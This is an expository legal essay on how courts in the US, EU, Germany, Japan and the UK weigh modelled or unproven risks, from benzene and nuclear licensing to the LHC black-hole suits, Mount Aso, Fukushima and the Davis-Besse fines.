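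OSHA might have won with its opponents' own figures. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two people every six years in a workforce of about 30,000. Over a 45-year career, the risk to each worker would be

2/30,000 × 45/6 = 1 in 2,000,

which is only half the risk in Stevens's second example. The agency rejected the estimate without offering one of its own. In 1987 it issued the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with a calculation that 45 years at the old level would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The missing calculation delayed the rule by nine years.

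Benzene regulators could count leukaemia deaths among workers with high exposures. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) warned that a demand for numbers could cause problems for climate policy because some effects of climate change are hard to quantify. But in 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, without requiring the agency to calculate a precise level of risk. The Clean Air Act and the workplace safety law are worded differently, so a regulator may need more evidence under one than under the other. Stevens noted that Congress sometimes makes industry prove that a substance is safe. Nuclear licensing law similarly puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

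### Deference to scientific predictions

In the 1970s the NRC had to estimate how much radioactive material would leak from a permanent underground store for nuclear waste, though no such store existed. It assumed that nothing would leak once the store was sealed, and told its licensing boards to apply that assumption to every new plant. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the assumption as far too optimistic.

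The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The NRC had openly discussed the uncertainty and had made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, for example that all the gases in the fuel would escape before the store was sealed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

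This kind of deference protected a regulator that feared a danger in the lead case, but it also protected one that assumed there was none in *Baltimore Gas*, so it does not always favour precaution. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* describes how hard this made it for people who wanted stricter rules for reactors. The courts did not require the NRC to speculate about problems beyond current technology or data, and the agency had to respond to objectors only if they had clear evidence of actual danger. Staff could recommend a licence despite an open safety question if they thought the problem so unlikely that it would be an "incredible event".

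Suppose engineers disagree about whether a reactor needs a second emergency pump. If the NRC explains its decision, a court will probably uphold it, whether the agency orders the pump or not. A neighbour who wants a judge to overrule the agency needs much stronger evidence than the agency needs to act.

A regulator must still explain its decision well. In the same month as *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court overturned a federal agency's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had barely considered requiring airbags alone. The NRC would therefore have to give proper reasons for dropping a reactor accident from its rules, as it would for adding one.

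### What changed in 2024

For 40 years, under a doctrine known as *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still consider the agency's view.

After the ruling, federal law still tells judges to uphold an agency's reasonable answer to a question of fact, such as whether lead from cars raises the level in children's blood. But judges now decide for themselves what a law means, including whether "endanger" covers a risk of harm. *Ethyl* was decided before *Chevron*, and although Wright spoke of deferring to the EPA, he also concluded that its reading of the law was correct, so that part of the decision looks fairly safe.

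Congress can also leave a definition to an agency. One of the Supreme Court's examples in *Loper Bright* was a law that lets the NRC define a "substantial safety hazard". Congress gave no such express instruction about "adequate protection", but judges may well continue to leave its meaning largely to the NRC.

Law and fact can be hard to separate in a dispute about a modelled accident. If the NRC decides that an accident expected once in 100,000 years is too likely to ignore, the plant's owner can argue that the agency has misread the law, and the agency can reply that it has made a technical judgement. The owner is more likely to win if the court treats the dispute as a question of law.

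### When an agency must study a remote accident

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of a major decision, such as licensing a reactor, before they make it, but it does not require them to choose the safest option. Because the Act only requires study, it can cover accidents for which the evidence would not justify an expensive safety rule.

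In 1975 the D.C. Circuit allowed the government to leave the worst reactor accidents out of its detailed study of a plant in North Carolina because it had judged them extremely unlikely. *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) showed how unlikely an accident must be to be left out of such a study. The NRC had concluded that owners could safely keep used fuel at their plants for at least 60 years after a reactor's licence expired, and that a permanent storage site would be available when necessary. New York, several other states, a Native American community and environmental groups challenged its analysis.

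The D.C. Circuit found several gaps in the NRC's analysis. The agency had not considered what would happen if the country never built a permanent store for spent fuel. It had looked at past leaks from fuel pools without properly examining whether future leaks might be worse. It had considered how likely fires in the pools were, but not how much damage they would do. The judges said an agency could skip examining the consequences only if the harm was so "remote and speculative" that its probability was effectively zero.

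The NRC stopped issuing final reactor licences and renewals for about two years while it prepared a new study. In that study, published in 2014, it examined the damage a fire could cause but still rated the overall risk as small because a fire was so unlikely. The D.C. Circuit upheld the study in 2016, leaving the states with a better analysis but no new safety equipment.

Appeal courts have disagreed about whether the NRC must consider deliberate attacks in its environmental reviews. The NRC refused to do so for a used-fuel store at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. It argued that an attack was too remote from its licensing decision, that nobody could calculate the probability, that the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public study might reveal secrets. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled against the NRC. The judges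 said the NRC could not reasonably dismiss the possibility of an attack as speculation while working hard to protect plants against one. They added that an agency can assess a risk in words even if it cannot calculate the probability.

In 2009 the Third Circuit took the opposite view in a case about renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. The judges thought the licence was too distant a cause of a terrorist attack to require a study, because the terrorists would be the direct cause. They also noted that the NRC had already studied sabotage in general terms and expected it to do no more damage than a severe accident.

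The two courts disagreed mainly about what counts as a cause, and neither had a reliable estimate of how likely an attack was. The Supreme Court did not take up the conflict, and the NRC's practice has been to study terrorism in environmental reviews only for sites in the Ninth Circuit. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope of environmental studies. Objectors may now find it harder to win cases like those over used fuel and Diablo Canyon.

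### Hypothetical risk in European law

The European Union's courts start from the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious threat before scientists have established whether it is real. The main limit is that authorities cannot act on a hypothetical risk, meaning one based on conjecture without scientific support.

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers gave animals the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. In 1998 the EU banned this use because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people. A related antibiotic used in hospitals might then stop working. Scientists had found resistant bacteria in animals and had evidence that resistance could spread, but nobody had proved that this had harmed a patient. The EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate risk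 to public health in the data from Denmark, which had raised the concern.

Pfizer, the only maker of virginiamycin, lost its case. The court required a scientific risk assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allowed, and enough data to show that the risk was more than conjecture. It did not require proof of the danger's existence or size. Politicians could decide how much risk was acceptable, but they could not insist on zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product is completely harmless. They could also depart from their scientific committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

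In *Gowan* (2010), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the test to fenarimol, a fungicide that the EU had restricted to a few crops for 18 months. Regulators feared that it interfered with hormones, but scientists were still developing the tests for that effect. The court upheld the restrictions, saying that regulators may act when studies are inconclusive if "the likelihood of real harm" persists should the risk materialise. That wording is awkward because it seems to require a judgment about how likely the harm is while assuming that the risk has already materialised. In practice, the court accepted a plausible scientific concern without requiring an estimate of how often the harm would occur.

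*Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021) concerned insecticides called neonicotinoids, which the European Commission had restricted in 2013 to protect bees. The EU's food safety agency had found high risks to bees from some uses and gaps in the data on others. Bayer argued that the Commission should have obtained a fuller assessment first. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not need an exhaustive assessment, because the precautionary principle applies when the science is uncertain.

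Authorities in the EU can still lose in court if they leave out an important part of the assessment. In 2018 a lower EU court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not examined their likely effects. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled against Denmark, which had banned foods with added vitamins unless its population needed those vitamins. Too much of some vitamins can be harmful, but Denmark had not assessed the risk of each one in detail.

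### Residual risk in German law

In the 1970s a German farmer challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor near his land at Kalkar. Fast breeders are designed to produce more nuclear fuel than they use, and Germany had little experience of running them. German law allowed a licence only if the applicant had taken the precautions against damage that the current state of science and technology required. An administrative court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether this rule was too general for such a dangerous technology.

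The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1978. It said that precautions must follow the latest scientific knowledge, even when they are expensive or difficult. If scientists think a precaution is necessary but engineers do not yet know how to build it, the authorities must refuse the licence.

The judges also recognised that nobody can rule out every accident, and that demanding complete certainty would forbid almost any use of technology. They therefore set the limit at "practical reason", meaning that a licence is lawful if, on the best available knowledge, serious damage is practically impossible. The court said all citizens must bear the residual risk as part of living in a technological society. It set no numerical threshold. The builders finished the Kalkar reactor in the 1980s, but it never went into operation.

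In a 1985 case about a planned reactor at Wyhl, Germany's highest administrative court ruled that authorities must consider possible damage even when scientists can neither confirm nor rule out its cause. A company seeking a licence therefore cannot treat everything unknown as residual risk. The court also said that authorities may not rely only on past accidents or the majority view among experts, and must take account of theoretical work and other defensible opinions.

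In 2008 the same court ruled on a neighbour's challenge to the licence for a used-fuel store at Brunsbüttel, near Hamburg. It held that the risk of terrorists deliberately crashing a plane into the store did not automatically fall within the residual risk, although nobody could calculate its probability. A lower court cancelled the licence in 2013 because the authorities had not properly investigated what a large airliner would do to the store. This result was much closer to the Ninth Circuit's view of Diablo Canyon than to the Third Circuit's view of Oyster Creek, but it went further than the Ninth Circuit, which required only a study.

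### One failure under each test

Suppose a new type of reactor relies on a valve for emergency cooling. Laboratory tests show that the valve's metal slowly becomes brittle and may crack when the valve opens, which would block the coolant. No reactor of this type has run for long. Experts put the yearly chance of a severe accident from this cause anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The regulator wants owners to inspect the valve every year and replace it every five years.

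The known mechanism helps most under *Ethyl* and the European cases, because the laboratory tests make the danger more than a hunch or a conjecture and the possible harm is very large. *Reserve Mining* would also support the order, but the same evidence might not justify an immediate shutdown if the owner can replace the valve within a few months.

Probability matters more under the Benzene test. Assume, for the sake of the calculation, that this test applied to the reactor's neighbours, that the plant will run for 40 years and that an accident would give each neighbour a 3% chance of dying. At the experts' highest frequency, each neighbour's risk is

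1/1,000 × 40 × 3/100 = 1.2 in 1,000,

slightly above Stevens's example of a risk that a reasonable person might well consider significant. At the lowest frequency it is 1.2 in a million, and the regulator might lose. Cautious assumptions are allowed, so the regulator could choose a figure near the top of the range if reputable engineers supported it. It could not skip the finding just because the range was wide.

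American environmental law would require a study of the accident's consequences, because its frequency might be as high as 1 in 1,000 a year, which is not effectively zero. The quality of that study would matter more than its conclusion. An agency that looked only at how often the valve might crack would repeat the NRC's mistake with fuel pools. If the agency also examined the consequences and gave sensible reasons for doing nothing, a court would probably uphold its decision under *Baltimore Gas*.

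A German applicant for a first licence would be in the weakest position. The tests show how the valve could fail, and nobody can say that failure is practically impossible. The authorities would therefore have to refuse the licence until the applicant changed the metal or found another way to prevent the accident.

Without the laboratory tests, a regulator might have only a critic's observation that new metals have surprised engineers before. That observation is true and might be a good reason to do the tests, but on its own it would amount to little more than a hunch under *Ethyl* and a hypothetical risk under *Pfizer*. Even in Germany, an applicant could argue that such a general worry was part of the residual risk.

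## Three disputes over modelled disasters

Judges seldom have to rule on a disaster that nobody has seen, but they have done so in cases about a particle collider near Geneva and a volcano in southern Japan. After the Fukushima accident, Japanese judges faced the related question of whether a forecast made years earlier had been good enough that someone should have acted on it.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

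The European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. The machine collides two beams of protons at a design energy seven times that of its nearest rival. Some theories of gravity implied that the collisions might create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this. A few critics feared that a black hole might survive, sink into the Earth and slowly consume it.

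CERN's safety group answered in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the atmosphere for billions of years, sometimes in collisions more energetic than any the LHC can produce. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost still, so it needs about 15,000 times the energy of one LHC proton to match a head-on collision between two of them. Astronomers have detected rays well above that energy. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Earth would have been destroyed long ago. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, an earlier review for a collider on Long Island, made the same argument about the Moon.

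The argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. One made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough for gravity to hold it. The safety group therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Cosmic rays hit those stars too, and astronomers can see very old ones that are still intact, so the group's conclusion did not depend on Hawking radiation.

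In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued several American agencies in Hawaii. They argued that the National Environmental Policy Act required the agencies to study the dangers of the Large Hadron Collider before helping to build it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), dismissed the case without considering whether the collider was safe. The Act applies only to a "major Federal action", and the court found that the American contribution was not one. The United States had paid $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion cost, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor added that Congress had not passed the Act to let scientists continue their disagreements about the collider in federal court.

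Wagner appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against him for a different reason in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury that entitles a person to sue. A win would have achieved nothing anyway, because CERN controlled the collider and was not properly before the court. Four years earlier, the same court had refused to let the NRC dismiss the risk of a terrorist attack on the Diablo Canyon plant as speculation. But the NRC licensed that plant and was already guarding it against attack, while no American agency controlled the collider or thought it dangerous.

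A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, sued in Germany because it has a vote on CERN's council. She asked the courts to make the government press for a limit on the collider's energy until experiments had disproved the danger. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), began with principles that favoured her. The greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act, and an apocalyptic harm must be practically impossible according to current science. If scientists are discussing an intelligible way that a catastrophe could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, a participating state must stop taking part in the project.

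She still lost, because she had not given a coherent account of the danger. Some of her arguments relied on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The judges said that a complainant, however large the disaster she fears, must address the evidence against her theory and cannot simply require the state to disprove it. Otherwise anyone could block an experiment by inventing a disaster to fit it. The judges contrasted her case with their earlier ones on nuclear power, in which everyone had agreed that the radioactive material could kill and the dispute was over whether engineers could contain it.

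The German ruling is more useful to future complainants than the American ones because it explains what sort of warning would oblige a state to act. Its drawback is that an outsider who has spotted a real danger may not be able to argue at the level of a professional physicist.

Neither country's courts looked closely at how CERN had reached its conclusion. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, argued that judges could do so without deciding the physics. He thought the usual methods failed here. A judge considering an injunction normally compares the harm of granting it with the harm of refusing it. Even a one-in-a-billion risk to nearly 7 billion people means about seven expected deaths, and if the judge also counts all future generations, hardly any probability is small enough to ignore. Expert witnesses are also a problem, because physicists may want to protect their careers and critics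 may be afraid of dying.

Johnson proposed that courts examine the people and methods behind the safety estimate. They could consider whether the theory might be defective, the scientists might have made mistakes, people had been credulous or neglectful, or bias had influenced the work. For example, a judge in the collider case might have asked, without needing any physics, how many of the reviewers worked for CERN and who outside it had checked their calculations.

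These questions would help a court detect the kind of model error Ord and colleagues describe, but they would not show how large the error was. Most experts on any very large machine have some connection with it, so an opponent could nearly always allege bias. Johnson's test therefore seems better suited to deciding whether to order an independent review than to deciding whether to ban an experiment. He expected courts to need a similar test again, perhaps for genetic engineering or artificially intelligent machines.

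The LHC began its high-energy collisions in March 2010, and nobody has detected a black hole there. That record adds little to the evidence from billions of years of cosmic rays.

### Mount Aso and the Ikata reactor

Japan already had a test rather like Johnson's. In the 1970s people living near the Ikata plant, on the island of Shikoku, challenged the licence for its first reactor. They lost, but the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning how to examine and make a determination on a dispute* (1992) set the rules for later cases. A licence is illegal if the regulator relied on unreasonable safety criteria, or on errors or omissions "that cannot be overlooked" in how the experts applied them. Judges rule on those questions and do not decide for themselves whether the reactor is safe. They apply current scientific standards, so research published after the licence was granted can count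 against it.

The residents bear the burden of proof in principle. But the regulator has all the documents, so it must first show, with evidence, that its criteria and review were reasonable. If it fails to do so, the court presumes they were unreasonable.

Courts still use this approach. According to Washinmura's *First Post-Fukushima Permit Revocation Overturned* (2026), the Osaka High Court restored the permit for the Ohi plant in May 2026. A lower court had found a serious omission in how the regulator dealt with earthquakes stronger than the average prediction. The High Court agreed that such earthquakes mattered but thought the owner's cautious calculations had allowed for them.

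People who want to stop a working reactor can also ask a civil court for an injunction against the company. Some courts have adapted the 1992 rules to these cases, so that the company must first show that the regulator's criteria and approval were reasonable. In 2017 residents sought an injunction against Ikata's third reactor because of Mount Aso, a volcano on the neighbouring island of Kyushu, 130 kilometres from the plant according to NS Energy. Engineers cannot protect a reactor from large pyroclastic flows, which are fast clouds of hot gas and rock that hug the ground, and Aso's travelled more than 130 kilometres in an eruption about 90,000 years ago.

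Under the regulator's volcano guide, a company first had to show that the chance of a dangerous eruption during the plant's life was small enough. If it could not, it had to estimate how large an eruption might be. If it could not do that either, it had to assume one as large as the biggest in the volcano's past. A site was unsuitable for a reactor if flows from an eruption of the estimated or assumed size might reach it.

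The Hiroshima High Court followed these steps in December 2017. Volcanologists could not tell decades ahead whether Aso would erupt or how violently, so the court assumed a repeat of its largest eruption. The company could not show that the flows would miss Ikata, so the site was unsuitable under the guide. Eruptions on that scale happen somewhere in Japan about once in 10,000 years, and hardly any other law deals with them. The judges recognised that society seems to accept the risk, but they did not think this allowed them to read an exception into the guide. They ordered the reactor to stay shut until the end of September 2018. *Hiroshima High Court's ruling suspends operations at Ikata Nuclear Power Plant*, by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, notes that the judges accepted the regulator's findings on earthquakes and terrorist attacks.

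The same court reversed the order on 25 September 2018, as Japan Press Weekly's *Court in reversal okays restart of operations of Ikata NPP No.3 reactor* (2018) reported. This time the judges found the guide unreasonable because it required predictions that no volcanologist could make, so the 1992 rule against unreasonable criteria helped the company. They instead considered the level of risk that society accepts. They reasoned that a huge eruption was very unlikely, that the government had no specific plans for one, and that most people did not seem to worry about it. Without good evidence that one was a real prospect during the plant's life, they would not call the reactor unsafe. The regulator had taken a similar view that March.

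The first ruling followed the guide more faithfully, but it required a company to provide an assurance that science could not give. The second was more practical, though its evidence of public acceptance was weak. People may have no plans for a huge eruption because they have never heard of the danger or can do nothing about it, and neither means that they accept a reactor that would make the disaster worse. In the second ruling's favour, an eruption that reached Ikata would already have devastated much of Kyushu. The reactor would matter most to people further away who survived the eruption and might then have to deal with the radiation.

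The injunction was expensive. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's trade body, reports that running the reactor improved its owner's earnings by 3.5 billion yen a month, or $31 million. If it had restarted when its inspection was due to end in February 2018 instead of that October, the owner would have gained about

8 × $31 million ≈ $250 million.

Later challenges have also failed. The High Court granted a second injunction in 2020 but overturned it in March 2021 (World Nuclear News, *Mixed court rulings for Japanese reactors*, 2021). In 2024 a court in Oita, on Kyushu, found no "concrete dangers" at the plant (The Japan Times, 2024).

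### The Fukushima forecast

In July 2002 a Japanese government research body published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the country's north-east coast. It covered a rare type that produces an unusually large tsunami. Its experts counted three in about 400 years and thought that another, of about magnitude 8.2, could happen anywhere along the deep-sea trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. If such earthquakes happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

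1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) ≈ 20%.

That was the published figure for the whole trench. For a stretch about a quarter as long, such as the one off Fukushima, it was about 6%.

The evidence was weak. The shareholders' judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, records that some experts doubted where or how one of the three earthquakes had started. Counting only the other two would have cut the estimated probability from 20% to about 14%. Disaster-planning officials would have preferred not to publish the assessment, and persuaded the research body to add a warning about its limits. In 2003 that body graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D.

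A committee of Japan's civil engineering society surveyed experts on the question in 2004. On average, the seismologists gave 60% weight to the view that these earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench and 40% to the view that they would not happen off Fukushima. A consultant working for the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), estimated, partly from this survey, that a 10-metre wave would reach one of the reactors slightly less than once in 100,000 years.

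In 2008 engineers applied the assessment to the plant by modelling the 1896 earthquake as if it had happened off Fukushima. The modelled wave reached 15.7 metres above the local reference level. The ground around the four oldest reactors was at 10 metres, so the water there would be up to 5.7 metres deep. Keeping it out would take a wall about 10 metres high, or a lower one combined with an offshore breakwater.

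TEPCO's engineers presented this result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, on 10 June. They told him that the assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but that scientists could not rule that conclusion out and the regulator's reviewers would probably insist on using it. In July Muto decided to ask the civil engineering society to study the question, and to build defences later if the results required them. The study was still unfinished in March 2011. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March, four days before the tsunami.

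Evacuees sued the state for failing to order better defences. The high courts found the state liable in most of the first cases, but the Supreme Court ruled for the state in June 2022 by three votes to one, as JAIF reported. The majority did not decide whether anyone should have foreseen the tsunami. It assumed that the regulator would have ordered a sea wall designed for the calculated wave, which was highest at the southern end of the site. The real earthquake, of about magnitude 9, released more than ten times as much energy as the forecast one, and the water also came over the eastern side, so the wall would probably not have kept it out. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented because he thought the regulator could also have required watertight doors and that these would have prevented the disaster.

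Later courts followed the majority. In *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, Japan's Ministry of Justice describes a Tokyo ruling of January 2024, which held that the state was not liable, whether or not officials could have foreseen such a wave. Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT) lists it among eight high court rulings that became final in January 2026 (*今回御報告する訴訟の一覧*, 2026).

In the criminal case, court-appointed lawyers charged Muto and two other executives with negligence over the deaths of 44 people caught up in the evacuation and injuries to 13 people in explosions at the plant. The lawyers argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant until it had a wall, not that it could have finished one in time.

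That choice largely decided the case. *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (Maeda 2025), a legal scholar's commentary, explains that in Japanese criminal law the danger must be foreseeable enough to justify the particular precaution the defendant failed to take. The Tokyo High Court thought a shutdown required strong evidence, because it is a drastic step and the company had a legal duty to supply electricity. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals on 5 March 2025. It agreed that the assessment had not shown a realistic possibility of a wave above 10 metres, because the assessment lacked positive support, had a low reliability grade and had not been fully accepted by safety and disaster officials.

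Justice Koichi Kusano agreed but suggested a charge that the lawyers had not brought. He thought the executives might have had a duty to report the 2008 calculation to the government promptly, and that their failure to do so might have contributed to the disaster.

Shareholders had meanwhile sued five former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, then about $97 billion, for the cost of compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors. The judges found the 2002 assessment reliable enough to require action. They accepted that asking the engineering society for advice was reasonable, but thought it inexcusable to do nothing else while waiting. They concluded that watertight doors would probably have prevented the accident. They cleared the fifth executive because by July 2010, when his failure began,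 it was probably too late to protect the plant.

This ruling and the Supreme Court's decision on the state's liability came less than four weeks apart. The Supreme Court assumed that TEPCO would have relied on a wall, while the District Court thought that sensible directors would also have sealed the buildings. So the courts reached opposite conclusions about whether action before 2011 would have helped, although both were considering the same wave and plant.

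The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award in June 2025. It compared the enormous damage an accident could do with the importance of the power supply. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants provided about 23% of their region's power. The court held that directors had a duty to act only if the tsunami was sufficiently foreseeable. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the judges found it was not. The shareholders had argued for measures such as moving emergency power to higher ground, according to Taipei Times (2025). But the court did not regard the forecast as "pressing data", in the words of MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, and there seems to be no published ruling yet.

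### Why the warnings carried different weight

The collider's critics never gave a court a mechanism that fitted what physicists already knew. In Japan, nobody doubted that volcanic flows or seawater could wreck a reactor, so the judges had to consider how likely those dangers were. The Japanese claimants got a serious hearing because the mechanism was known, but most of them still lost.

Agreement among experts did not reliably decide these disputes. It counted heavily against the collider's critics. But volcanologists also agreed that they could not predict a giant eruption, and the Hiroshima court treated this first as a reason to stop the reactor and then as a reason to disregard the guide. The seismologists' 60% measured support for the view that a certain kind of earthquake could happen off Fukushima. This is a much weaker claim than a prediction that one would happen soon, so the figure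 would not by itself meet a civil standard of "more likely than not".

The judges wanted more evidence for more burdensome precautions, and claimants had some control over how burdensome their requests were. Shutting the Fukushima plant would have removed a large source of electricity for years. Watertight doors would have been far cheaper, and reporting the calculation to the regulator would have taken almost no effort. The German complainant asked only for the collider to run at lower energies, but that would have ruled out the experiments it was built for. A claimant with a doubtful forecast may therefore do better to ask for a modest interim measure than for a shutdown.

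The burden of proof made the most difference at Ikata. The collider's critics had to show a credible danger before anyone had to answer them, and the lawyers prosecuting TEPCO's executives had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. At Ikata the company had to make its case first, so in 2017 the residents could win without proving that Mount Aso would erupt. They lost the following year because the court no longer required the company to rule out an eruption.

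## Enforcing a rule when nobody has been hurt

In the disputes over Fukushima and Mount Aso, judges had to decide whether a forecast was good enough to justify a precaution. A regulator enforcing an existing rule can usually avoid that question. If a licence forbids running a reactor with a leak in its cooling system, the regulator must show that the reactor ran with a leak, but not that the leak would have led to a meltdown.

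### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

Acid leaked onto the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and made a hole the size of a pineapple, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The lining beneath the hole held, and nobody was hurt.

The plant's licence banned operation with any leak from the "pressure boundary", the steel that holds in the hot cooling water. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) proposed fines of $5.45 million, of which $5 million was for running the reactor with a leak from May 2000 to February 2002. The rest was for failing to clean the lid properly or find the source of the acid, and for giving incomplete and inaccurate information about both.

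The NRC cited heavy deposits of boric acid on the lid as proof of the leak. The company knew about the deposits, and leaks from other parts of the system could not explain all of them. The agency did not have to estimate when the lining would have burst.

The danger did affect the size of the fine. The NRC would not usually fine an owner for this sort of violation unless it had actual consequences, but it made an exception because it had put the problem in its most serious risk category. The law allowed a fine for each day of the violation, at a rate that rose in November 2000:

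169 × $110,000 + 471 × $120,000 ≈ $75 million.

The NRC asked for only a fifteenth of that. It said it fines companies to deter violations rather than to punish them, and that the long shutdown for repairs had already cost this company a great deal.

The company had paid the fine by January 2006, when it agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution for false statements, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). In August 2001 the NRC had asked owners of similar reactors to inspect their lids for cracks by the end of the year or justify running past that date. The company sent five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough. It later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency. The larger payment therefore did not depend on how close the plant had come to an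 accident.

### Orders that take effect at once

Regulators sometimes need to stop a danger before they can hold a hearing. The eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* lets the NRC issue an order because of a violation or simply because of "potentially hazardous conditions". The owner normally has 20 days to answer and can demand a hearing. But if public health or safety requires it, or the violation was wilful, the NRC can make the order effective immediately.

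The owner can then ask the presiding officer to lift the order until the full hearing, arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The owner must first offer evidence for this. As the NRC confirmed in the Federal Register (2015), its staff must then persuade the presiding officer that they have "adequate evidence". The agency has compared this standard to the probable cause that American police need for an arrest, which is less than a conviction requires. The order stays in force during the challenge and, even if the presiding officer sides with the owner, until the Commission has considered the matter.

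This procedure is suitable when there is some physical evidence of danger, such as a cracked pipe or a failed test. It would not support an order based only on a general fear that the plant might have an undiscovered fault. An order that adds a new requirement to a licensed plant must also satisfy the backfit rule, unless the owner agrees to it.

Officials may still be reluctant to use such a power. In November 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse by the end of the year, but the agency accepted the company's offer to shut it down in mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency seemed to have informally required "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut a plant, which the NRC's chairman disputed. The NRC later said it would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leak.

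### Offences of exposing people to risk

Davis-Besse's owner broke a specific condition of its licence. Some laws go further and make people liable for creating a danger, even if they have broken no more specific rule and no harm follows. This precautionary liability can take the form of a regulatory offence, a more serious crime, an injunction or damages, and each requires different evidence.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act makes it an offence for an employer to expose the public to risks that it was reasonably practicable to avoid. The Science Museum in London was convicted under the Act after inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a dangerous form of pneumonia, in its air-conditioning system. The museum argued that the prosecution had to show that the bacteria had escaped into air that people might breathe. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 1993, holding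 that a risk means a possibility of danger, so it was enough that the bacteria might have escaped.

In *Chargot* (2008), a worker died when his dumper truck overturned and buried him in soil. Nobody saw the accident, and the employer complained that the prosecution had not identified what the company should have done differently. The House of Lords held that the prosecution had only to prove that the work exposed people to a material risk. The employer then had to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. The offence does not require a death, although the death here made the risk much easier to prove.

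The Court of Appeal set a limit the same year, when it quashed the conviction of a headmaster who had been prosecuted after a small boy jumped from playground steps and later died. The judges said the risk must be real, not fanciful or hypothetical, and they gave weight to the fact that children had used the steps every day without an accident. A clean record can therefore help a defendant if a real danger would have caused frequent accidents, but it should help much less against a charge of risking a very rare catastrophe.

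### Reckless endangerment

Many American states also have a crime of reckless endangerment. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft published in 1962, applies it to anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". To be reckless, the accused must consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Someone who points a gun at another person can be guilty even if the gun never goes off.

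The prosecution must therefore prove what the accused knew. An engineer who carelessly fails to notice a danger is not reckless under this definition, but one who reads a warning, understands it and hides it may be. The Davis-Besse prosecutions were for false statements, but they show that the outcome can depend on what kind of knowledge must be proved. In 2007 a jury convicted David Geisen, a former engineering manager, under a standard that let it convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth. Two years later an NRC licensing board, which required actual knowledge, lifted the agency's ban on his working in the industry because it was not convinced he had known that his statements were false.

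Prosecutors who charge endangerment can avoid a difficult argument about cause. In 1976 an explosion at a chewing-gum factory in New York killed six workers. The company's insurer had warned it about explosive dust, but New York's highest court dismissed the homicide charges in 1980 because the prosecution could not show that the company should have foreseen what set the dust off. A charge of reckless endangerment would probably not have required that proof, since the crime is creating the danger.

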